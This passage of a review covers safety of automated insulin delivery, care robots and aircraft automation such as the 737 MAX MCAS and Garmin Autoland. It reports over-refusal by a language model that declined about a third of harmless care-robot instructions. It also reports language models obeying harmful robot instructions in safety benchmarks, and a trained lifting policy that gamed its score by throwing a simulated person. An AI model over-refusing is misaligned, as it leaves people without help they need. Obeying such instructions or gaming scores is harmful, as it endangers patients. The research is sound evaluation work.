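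*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 randomised trials and found an even larger gain in adults with type 2 diabetes. Their time in range rose by 22 percentage points, although the trials included only 786 people.

Results from everyday use are similar to those from trials. Boughton and Hovorka collected these figures:

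| System | Users in the dataset | Time in automatic mode | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Over 100,000 | 90% | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| Omnipod 5 | Nearly 70,000 | 94% | 64.2% | 1.0% |
| Control-IQ | Over 20,000 | 94% (from a smaller dataset) | 71.5% | 1% |
| DBLG1 | Over 3,500 | 95% | 72.1% | 0.9% |
| CamAPS FX | 1,800 | 95% | 72.6% | 2.3% |
| Open-source systems | 558 | 83% | 73% | 2.8% |

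The table can't rank the systems, because their users differ in age and in how well they controlled their glucose beforehand.

The evidence on severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, is weaker. Steiman de Visser and colleagues counted only 19 among 841 young people. The pooled risk was 1.7 times as high with automation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.60, so the trials are compatible with a moderate fall or a large rise. Automation also cut time with glucose below 70 by only about five minutes a day. Adults and children who had been injecting insulin gained more in a randomised trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. Among participants whose average glucose was already fairly good, automation cut time below 70 by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day.

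Larger datasets give some idea of how often severe lows happen. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers more than 8,600 CamAPS FX users and more than 500,000 days of use, with 11 reported severe lows. That is about 0.8 per 100 years of use, against 1.82 in the automated group of the trial that compared automation with injections. The systems and users differed, and some of the gap may also come from reporting, since trial staff ask every participant about severe lows. Seven of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow an excessive dose that the user gave by hand.

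### More ketoacidosis with automation

In the trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues pooled, seven of the eight cases of ketoacidosis occurred with automated delivery. The automated groups were larger overall, which explains part of the imbalance, but their pooled rate was still 2.24 times as high (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). HealthDay's *Study Explores Effect of Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy on Diabetic Complications* (2025) reports that a population-based study of young people also found an increase in ketoacidosis. The study found no overall change in severe low blood sugar, but fewer episodes that ended in a coma.

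The likely cause is interrupted insulin delivery through the pump's tubing. Pumps carry only fast-acting insulin, so the user has little insulin left in the body a few hours after the flow stops. If the tube comes loose, the sensor shows rising glucose and the software raises the dose, but none of it reaches the body. Infusion-set failures accounted for four of the 13 ketoacidosis cases in the CamAPS FX dataset, and in six the closed loop was not running. Some participants in the trials' comparison groups injected long-acting insulin, which protects against such interruptions, so part of the extra risk may come from wearing a pump rather than from automating it.

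### When the system leaves automatic mode

A system may leave automatic mode when the sensor signal is lost or unreliable. The pump then typically continues with a preset background dose. The user has to find the fault, check glucose with a finger-prick test if necessary, and decide on any correction. A system that is in automatic mode 94% of the time is still out of it for almost an hour and a half a day on average.

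This work put many people off the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system. In a study of 79 patients, whose abstract is on Stanford Health Care's website, at least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months and 33% by twelve. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that about half of the children and young adults in another study still used automatic mode after six months, and 30% had given up the system altogether. The Endocrine Society (2019) reported that nearly a fifth of first-time users in a further study had stopped, mainly because they struggled with the system's technical demands.

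Medtronic's later 780G leaves automatic mode less often and sounds fewer alarms, and *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* reports that more users stay with it. This fits the view that interruptions drove people away from the 670G. But the 780G also controls glucose better and can use a sensor that needs no calibration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interruptions. The high percentages in the table of everyday use may also be too high, because people who abandon a system early contribute little data.

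As automation improves, users may find it harder to take over in the cases where it still stops. The iLet, an insulin pump made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's weight to start and works out every other setting itself. Someone who has used nothing else may not know how much insulin to take when it stops.

### Recalls of pumps and sensors

In the largest recent pump recall, a safety feature on some Tandem Mobi pumps detects a blockage that isn't there and suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Suspending insulin makes sense when a low is predicted, but it is safe only briefly when glucose is normal or high. The designers also relied on a person to respond to the alarm, even though that person may be asleep.

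Two other Tandem faults, neither of them in the dosing algorithm, had the same result. HCAM's *FDA Alert* describes faulty speaker wiring that could shut down the t:slim X2 pump, and lists 59 reported injuries. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes a phone app that drained the pump's battery by repeatedly crashing and restarting.

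Dosing software has had faults too. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes an error in how Control-IQ+ filled gaps in the sensor data. If the reading was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the software could miscalculate the trend and give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off the automation and run the pump on their preset profile. Another defect could trigger an unexpected correction dose in pumps paired with a particular sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*.

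The deaths in these notices involve Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, some of which gave readings below the true glucose level. Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the alert covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, but that all seven deaths occurred elsewhere. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, and the FDA describes harm from their own decisions, such as skipping insulin or eating too much carbohydrate. An automated pump could also wrongly withhold insulin because of a false low reading. The notice does not give the number of injured people who used one.

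### Anaesthesia, blood pressure and ventilation

Hospitals can use the same kind of loop with a clinician in the room. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* compares insulin control with closed-loop delivery of propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery. The controller typically reads a brain-activity monitor and changes the infusion rate in response. Similar loops adjust a drug's dose to keep blood pressure steady, or change a ventilator's settings based on oxygen and carbon dioxide readings.

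Propofol and many blood-pressure drugs act within minutes, so a controller can correct a wrong dose much sooner than an insulin pump can. But their speed also leaves less time to respond when the signal fails. If an electrode comes loose or an electrosurgical instrument obscures the brain signal, the anaesthetist has to set the propofol rate by hand, using blood pressure, heart rate and movement as guides. Stopping the infusion instead could let the patient wake during the operation. A ventilator that loses its oxygen reading likewise has to keep delivering breaths while a clinician checks the patient and chooses the settings.

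## What are the dangers when a robot feeds, lifts or guides a frail person?

Automated insulin pumps have a large record of everyday use, but robots that feed, lift or turn people have almost none because most robots in care homes never touch a resident.

### What care homes use now

Two-thirds of Japanese residential care homes use a bed sensor every day, but only 9.1% use a transfer aid, which helps move someone between bed and wheelchair. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) gives these figures and notes that transfer aids receive more subsidy. Inquirer's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's aging population* describes a similar pattern at Zenkoukai, a care operator in Tokyo. Sensors under its mattresses reduce the need for night rounds, and a doll-sized robot leads residents in songs and stretching.

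Other robots only carry things. D1, a wheeled humanoid, carried dishes during a hospital trial in Nagoya (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). It also delivered objects on spoken request at a Tokyo care facility, but its arm shook when it tried to pour from a glass jug (凤凰网, 2026, *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车*). Shaking like that would be dangerous if the robot were handling hot tea or feeding someone with a fork.

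A few feeding arms are on sale, including Obi and the Neater Eater, both cited in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Autonomous robots that bathe, turn or lift people are mostly prototypes, though 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把"老人"抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) reports pilots of care robots in Chinese care homes. The prototypes still fail often. In *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot that washed people's backs and legs and scratched their forearms completed about 80% of these tasks with 12 participants, compared with about 90% in simulation.

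### Force on skin and bone

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) compares a robot's peak force with the force at which pain begins. It uses thresholds of 100 newtons (N) for the muscles of the forearm and shoulder and 60 N, about the weight of a 6 kg object, for the abdomen.

A single force limit is not enough, because injury also depends on the area of contact. A force of 60 N is a gentle push when spread over a palm of 100 square centimetres, but the pressure is a hundred times higher through a fingertip of one square centimetre. A hand that drags sideways can also tear thin skin at a force that would not hurt a healthy adult, and designers cannot use the onset of pain to predict when a weakened bone will break.

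Designers can reduce the force of an unexpected contact with compliant control, which makes the arm behave like a spring:

force = stiffness × distance between the arm's target and its actual position

Suppose the robot's camera places a shoulder 2 cm too low, so the arm's target is 2 cm inside the body. A soft arm presses lightly but sags under a load. The last column assumes that each arm carries 25 kg, half the weight of a 50 kg person.

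| Stiffness (N per metre) | Force from a 2 cm error | Sag under 25 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 N | 5 cm |
| 1,000 | 20 N | 25 cm |
| 500 | 10 N | 50 cm |

A robot that scratches a person's arm can therefore be much softer than one that lifts a body. A lifting robot can stay soft if it adds a constant upward force equal to the person's estimated weight. But if the estimate is wrong by 5 kg, or 2.5 kg per robot arm, the softest arms in the table will move the person about 5 cm up or down.

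### Turning a person in bed

Carers turn people onto their sides to change a diaper or to prevent bedsores. Waseda University in Tokyo is developing a humanoid, AIREC, to do this and other care work. It has two arms and a wheeled base, and it weighs 150 kg.

*Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024), an early study, used a mannequin weighing only 8 kg. Repositioning it took about 30 N, but a stray force of about 1 N could shift it. A real person would take far more force to reposition and would be less likely to be shifted by accident.

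In *Automated Repositioning from Supine to Lateral with a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues planned the robot's movements to suit each body. A wide-angle camera and a depth camera measure the positions of the joints. Software treats the surface on which the body rolls as a cone with its tip cut off, and rolls this shape from 0 to 90 degrees to predict where each joint will go. The robot's hands follow the predicted path. In every mannequin test, the robot lifted one side of the body by more than 48 degrees.

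*It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, the team's next paper, reports that AIREC turned all six mannequins onto their sides. The researchers repeated the movement with seven people in their 20s to 60s. They planned three versions, in which the robot turned the knee 0, 15 or 30 degrees before it pushed the shoulder. They stopped using the 0-degree version because some participants reported pain.

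The team had already calculated that turning the knee first should reduce the force on the shoulder, so their model correctly predicted which version would be harshest. However, the model left out the robot's fingers, which caught on people's shoulders and hurt them. Participants also disliked having the shoulder pressed down as it turned. Matsumura and colleagues suggest a lower-friction hand that slides in from the side.

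These participants could say when something hurt, which a person with advanced dementia may be unable to do. Healthcare professionals in the study also warned that people who need frequent turning often have fragile skin or contractures (joints that no longer move fully). In a 2025 press demonstration, a researcher played the elderly patient, according to a photo caption in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the AIREC project, did not expect the robot to be ready for care facilities until around 2030.

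### Lifting a person out of bed

Between 2006 and 2015, Japanese robots lifted people from bed to chair and back, but a caregiver had to help, for example by raising the legs. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Into My Arms* that a humanoid robot moved a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair without such help, which they believe is a first for a humanoid.

AIREC's software learned its policy by trial and error in simulation, earning points for good results. A comparison version earned points mainly for bringing the simulated person closer to the wheelchair. The researchers trained it five times on the longer route. One policy carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person through the air, one flipped the person through a full circle, and only one succeeded. The score did not penalise throwing, so all five were reasonable ways to earn points.

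Miller and colleagues then withheld most of the points for transport unless the robot's hands and lower arms stayed close to the body, and added a rough path for the body to follow. With both changes, the robot carried the person in much the same way after every training run. This removed the failures the researchers had noticed, but a score could still omit something harder to see in simulation, such as friction on the skin.

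The physical demonstration was easier than a real transfer. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and 凤凰网 reports that the team loosely secured its wrists and knees. AIREC also replayed a recorded movement instead of adjusting to what the mannequin did, so this did not test the closed loop. Some replays of the same movement failed.

AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away requires 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. They appear to have counted the person's whole weight on each shoulder. If the two arms shared the weight equally, each motor would still need to produce about 245 newton-metres.

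The robot can also lose its balance while holding someone. If a 150 kg robot holds a 50 kg person half a metre in front of its own centre of mass, their combined centre of mass is 12.5 cm further forward than the robot's alone. If that combined centre is a metre above the floor, braking at 1 metre per second squared has the same effect as moving it another 10 cm forward. If the wheels do not extend far enough forward, the robot will tip onto the person. AIREC has a monitor that calculates where these combined forces act on the floor and halts the robot if that point leaves the area between its wheels.

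But a halt can leave the person hanging in the robot's arms, which keep pressing on the same skin, and the person may slip or struggle. A sudden halt during forward movement also makes tipping more likely. Letting go is usually worse, because a person released 60 cm above the floor lands in about a third of a second, before a carer could react. An emergency stop for a lifting robot therefore has to keep supporting the person until someone can help or the robot can lower them safely.

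### Walking with a robot

A robot that guides someone's walking must support a person who may stumble at any moment. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), 24 people aged 68 to 88 walked beside a wheeled humanoid without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it, or resting a forearm on its arm. Participants reported more safety, trust and comfort when they held the wrist or rested a forearm, the positions that also had the larger contact forces.

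People who trust a robot may lean on it more heavily, so a sudden stop or a soft arm that gives way could make them fall. The study could not measure this risk well, because all the participants were healthy and not frail. They normally walked at 1.16 metres per second, while the robot moved at no more than 0.5. An experimenter also steered the robot by remote control from about two metres behind, so the study tested how people respond to touch, not whether a robot can guide them by itself.

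### Feeding and choking

A feeding robot can injure a person's mouth, and it can cause choking even when it delivers food correctly. If the next bite arrives before the person has swallowed the last one, food may enter the airway. A force sensor on the fork can't detect this, and an emergency stop doesn't remove the food. The robot would need to detect whether the person has swallowed. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*, reports from Japan on AI that monitors swallowing, but a carer would still have to be close enough to respond.

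In their June 2026 study, Wu and colleagues concentrated on the robot's surroundings. Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the room, the people and the robot, including any tool it holds. It then applies fixed safety rules, such as a minimum distance from people. A language model adds preferences for the situation, such as not blocking the user's view of the television. In its simplest form, the rule for keeping a distance is:

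maximum approach speed = constant × (distance − minimum distance)

If the constant is 2 per second, the robot may approach at 40 cm per second when it is 20 cm outside the limit and at 10 cm per second when it is 5 cm outside, but it may not move any closer once it reaches the limit. The rule slows the robot, but a person can still move suddenly towards it. The rule can't apply while a fork enters someone's mouth, so the robot switches to compliant control for that step and makes an emergency stop if the force exceeds a preset threshold.

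In simulated homes, the robot satisfied all its rules and preferences 96.1% of the time when feeding someone watching television, but only 65.9% of the time when bathing someone in bed. Perfect information about the scene would have raised the bathing figure to just 73.5%, so better cameras would not be enough. Some of the failures were probably harmless, since the score counts preferences as well as safety rules.

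The researchers also tested feeding and food preparation with real people, but each scenario had only five participants, aged 20 to 26. The participants rated how safe the robot felt, how appropriately it behaved and how satisfied they were. In social dining, their ratings were higher with the rules than without them. Ratings were also high when the robot helped with cooking, but the team did not test cooking without the rules, for safety reasons.

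We can learn very little about frail users from these results. A 23-year-old can turn away from a badly aimed fork, swallow normally and tell the robot to stop. Someone with a tremor, a stiff neck or dementia may not be able to do any of these. People can also feel safe when they are not. Even if none of five people came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 45%. Wu and colleagues note that the people who most need such robots are the least represented in the robots' training data.

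### Everyday use, and what people want from a failure

Homes add problems that short laboratory tests miss. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots and sensors in both kinds of home. Noise makes speech recognition less reliable, and some residents have difficulty speaking. Docking stations and cables can become obstacles, and corridors must stay clear for evacuation, which limits where a large robot can wait or dock. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a robot that moves a patient with a separate transfer device. The robot's developers found that the shape of the bed could make the procedure fail.

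When a device fails in a care home, trained staff may be able to reset or reposition it, but in private homes relatives often do the troubleshooting. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may switch off a technically capable system if its alerts add to their work. They recommend measuring false alarms per day, recovery time after faults and staff workload, which matter more to a night nurse than laboratory accuracy. *Lessons Learnt from Deploying ARI in Residential Care* (2022) describes a gradual introduction for a social robot. Staff and users first had hands-on training. The team then planned to test the robot with five users and a caregiver for two weeks before letting it operate by itself with ten users.

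For *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025) held seven workshops in the UK with frail older people, carers and healthcare professionals. Participants accepted that any technology will sometimes fail, but wanted robots to "fail safely", without injuring users or leaving them stranded. They suggested that an imagined robot that offers an arm on the stairs could call for help. This would be useful only if the robot also kept the person steady until help came. Participants also worried about tripping over robots, so they wanted machines that were easy to see but otherwise unobtrusive.

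Nobody in the workshops wanted to use an imagined toileting robot, although most thought it could help people with greater needs. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), Zhong and Schmiedel asked residents, staff and relatives about a robot that would escort residents to therapy, and found that they valued calmness and collaboration as well as safety and privacy. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), older people want help preventing falls, while caregivers want help moving people.

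### Would the robot refuse a harmful request?

A robot that moves perfectly can still cause harm if it follows a bad instruction. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models judge tasks for a robot, using prompts that described the objects to move without naming the harm. Models accepted several dangerous tasks, including taking away a person's mobility aid, which could leave that person unable to reach the toilet or escape a fire.

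Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, ran a larger test with newer models. They gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room, then issued 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. On average, 54.4% of the models' responses broke medical ethics rules. The average was 13.5% for Claude models, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Llama. The GPT average includes the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a rate of 93.3%.

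Newer models were generally safer, but additional training on medical text brought no clear improvement. A simple reminder to behave responsibly also helped little, lowering the violation rate of the worst models from 90.1% to 84.6%. Some newer models were too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of harmless instructions, and refusing a reasonable request for help can be dangerous in a care home.

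These percentages depend partly on the grading. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, graded all the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 by hand. Some instructions are harmful only in certain contexts. One told the robot to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine, which could be right if a doctor had ordered it. A robot would need to identify who is speaking and recognize when to ask a nurse first. The test includes no models released after April 2026, so it doesn't show how newer ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, would behave.

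### Do robots replace human care?

The best evidence on staffing goes against the worry that care homes will use robots to employ fewer carers, leaving residents with less human contact. Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* describes a study of about 860 Japanese nursing homes, based on survey data from 2017. Homes that adopted robots had fewer problems keeping staff and employed 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses.

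Care homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in other ways, such as having more money. The researchers therefore used differences in regional subsidies, which made robots cheaper in some places than in others. This is a good way to estimate how robots affect staffing if the subsidies influenced staffing only through robots, but it would mislead if regions with generous subsidies also did other things to attract carers.

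All the growth was among non-regular staff, who are often part-time, so 28% more care workers does not necessarily mean 28% more hours of care. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* also reports only that robots could "potentially" improve the quality of care.

The study covered transfer aids, including devices that carers wear, machines that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, and monitoring and communication systems, including social robots. Most of these help a carer who remains responsible for the resident. A robot that could lift or feed someone by itself might affect staffing very differently, because a home could leave the resident alone with it.

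## What happens when aircraft automation meets a situation it was not built for?

Care robots are mostly prototypes, but automation has helped to fly airliners for decades. Almost all of it is hand-designed, so its accidents are not failures of machine learning. They still matter for embodied AI because a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of sensors and work with the same pilots. A design fault also affects every aircraft of that type. The evidence is unusually good because crash investigators publish their findings and flight recorders show what the software and the pilots did from second to second. Most of the surgical injuries in the FDA's files have no comparable record.

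### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of the first crash, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

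MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack above a threshold. It could tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT concluded that the standard installation test should have revealed the error. The engineer said the test result was satisfactory, but the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

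On the next flight, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The captain then switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and the pilots trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta. The captain recorded the speed and altitude warnings in the aircraft's log, but not the shaking column or the runaway trim. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the air-pressure system, which was not the cause, and cleared the aircraft to fly.

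A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain kept countering it with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. During the handover, one MCAS command moved the trim nose-down from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After several more cycles he was pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds (about 46 kg), and the aircraft was still descending. All 189 people on board died.

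MCAS reset each time a pilot used the trim switches, and it could then issue another full nose-down command on top of any nose-down trim that remained. It had no equivalent of the limit in an insulin pump that reduces new doses to account for insulin still active in the body.

### What the pilots and the safety analysis were missing

Boeing's manuals and training did not mention MCAS. A cockpit message was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing knew about the error but had concluded that it did not affect safety and left it for the next software update. KNKT found that the missing message also hampered the repair. If the message had appeared, the crew of the previous flight would most likely have logged it, and the procedure for that message would have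 led engineers to check the sensor.

The decision to use one sensor followed from a safety rating. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous", because it expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it using the trim controls. Test pilots tried the failure in a simulator, but only up to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, the limit in the original design. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed but never simulated the failure at that limit. It also did not simulate repeated activations, because engineers and test pilots had judged them no worse than a single one.

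The simulator test also left out the other effects of a bad sensor. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding in a false angle, so the test pilots never had to deal with a shaking column or conflicting airspeeds while they worked out why the nose was dropping. The NTSB compares the real crews' confusion with that on Air France flight 447 in 2009. On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, faster than the three seconds Boeing had allowed, but he did not begin to trim until MCAS had finished its ten-second command.

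For a "hazardous" failure, designers have to show that the sensors have less than a one-in-10-million chance of failing, which KNKT notes generally means using two. Boeing's records show that in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is about one per 10 million hours, which puts a single sensor right at the limit even without counting faults later in flight. Few pilots would ever get such a warning, but the 737 fleet had about three every two years.

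Telling pilots about the problem did not prevent the second accident. In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the flight manual describe the repeated nose-down commands and instruct pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was already too far nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had switched the system back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

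Investigators still disagree about how much blame belongs to the MCAS software. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's KNKT listed nine contributing factors and criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination as well as Boeing. For the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause. Flightradar24 reports that the American and French accident authorities then took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments.

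The night before the crash, other pilots landed the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault, which is the best argument for blaming the crew that crashed. But the earlier crew had help from a third pilot in the observer's seat, who warned that the aircraft was diving, and they still needed almost four minutes. A design that depends this much on skill and luck will eventually fail somewhere in a large fleet.

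MCAS worked as programmed, and a learned controller relying on the same single sensor would have received the same false angle. Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have exposed the fault before takeoff, because their readings already differed by 21 degrees. Two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but detecting the disagreement would have been enough for the software to switch MCAS off and leave the flying to the pilots.

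### How Garmin's Autoland works

MCAS relied on alert pilots to correct its mistakes, whereas Emergency Autoland, from the avionics company Garmin, is meant for flights on which no pilot can act. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for nearly four hours with unresponsive pilots before it crashed, killing all six people on board. Garmin made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016, and the FAA certified the system in 2020.

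A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways this can happen. In one, the software detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. In the other, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode takes the aircraft to a lower altitude, for example after a loss of cabin pressure, and then makes the same check. If the pilot does not respond in either case, Autoland takes over.

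The flight then proceeds in these steps:

1. The autopilot and automatic throttle hold the aircraft steady, or climb if terrain is close, while the software chooses an airport. It considers weather, wind, runway length, distance and fuel.
2. The system transmits an emergency code and a mayday call. It waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, then announces "pilot incapacitation", its position and the runway it will use.
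3. The aircraft flies to the airport, circling if it needs to lose height, and lowers the landing gear and flaps.
4. It touches down, follows the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It stays on the runway and keeps announcing that a disabled aircraft is there.

This plan doesn't cover many ordinary hazards. The FAA warns that Autoland doesn't check notices of closed runways, avoid other aircraft or follow controllers' instructions. It doesn't detect people or vehicles on the runway, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and doesn't try to land until the signal returns. The Air Current adds that Autoland can't abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt, a maneuver called a go-around.

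These limits are easier to accept when the alternative is an almost certain crash. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland succeeds in 99 of 100 emergencies. If the pilot is unconscious and no one else can fly, it cuts the risk of a crash from nearly 100% to 1%. But if two healthy pilots would land safely 999 times in 1,000, handing the flight to Autoland raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, unless they catch its mistakes. The certification followed the same reasoning. Phil Straub, head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company had argued for a lower reliability requirement than the one for airliners' automatic landing systems, because Autoland would operate only once the pilots could no longer fly. He would not specify which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

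### The first real emergency had two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots put on their oxygen masks and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The aircraft turned northeast and descended to 18,000 feet. According to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, which draws on tracking data, it was still level at that altitude, over high terrain, about 25 nautical miles from its destination near Denver. It landed safely about 36 minutes after take-off.

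Both pilots were conscious throughout and chose to leave Autoland engaged. In a statement quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the operator explained that the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The pilots could cancel Autoland at any time, but they couldn't take back the radio while leaving it to fly the aircraft.

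Meanwhile, the system falsely announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. One of the pilots reported the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, where another crew heard him speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask. But no human voice from the aircraft reached the airport tower's frequency, and the controller told other traffic that the King Air had no radio. The tower closed the airport and sent out emergency vehicles. An early version of ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) repeated the claim that the pilot was incapacitated, which the editors later corrected.

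Autoland succeeded at the flying, taking an aircraft with a real fault through cloud and ice in mountainous terrain to a safe landing. Garmin called this the first use of Autoland from start to finish in an actual emergency. Keeping it engaged would also have protected the pilots if an oxygen mask had later failed and they had lost consciousness.

The software also acted on a wrong assumption about the crew. Autoland cannot directly measure consciousness. By the FAA's description, it should take over after an emergency descent only if the pilots don't respond, so either they did not answer the check or the King Air's version works differently. Published accounts do not settle which. The announcement was wrong in either case. A more accurate one, such as "Autoland active, crew condition unknown", would have been easy to write and would have given controllers the same warning.

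Pilots also disagree about the crew's decision. Casey and Casey, *He Says, She Says*, presents the opposing views of two married flight instructors. Joe Casey argues that the landing was "not a save", because this crew could have landed without help. In his experience of thousands of training exercises, pilots who take the controls first handle a loss of pressure best, and those who start by pressing buttons handle it worst. Deanna Casey would probably have switched Autoland off too, but she defends the decision as one of several safe options for people under severe stress. Her defence of these two pilots is convincing, but one good outcome doesn't resolve his concern about what other pilots will learn from them.

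A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* objects that a human pilot could have descended almost immediately because lower ground lay to the west, whereas Autoland flew east across the mountains and stayed at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes. Tracking data show that the aircraft was level at that height, where people still need extra oxygen. This did not matter with two working masks, but it could have harmed a passenger without one.

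The rules for such a case are unclear in practice. King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes the system as a tool for incapacitation and other emergencies. But the FAA-approved flight manual, which The Air Current quotes, limits it to emergencies that result from incapacitation. The operator relied on a general rule that lets a captain depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The flight manual also gives pilots little help supervising Autoland and does not mention that it can't go around. A crew that expected it to abandon a bad approach might wait too long to take over. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

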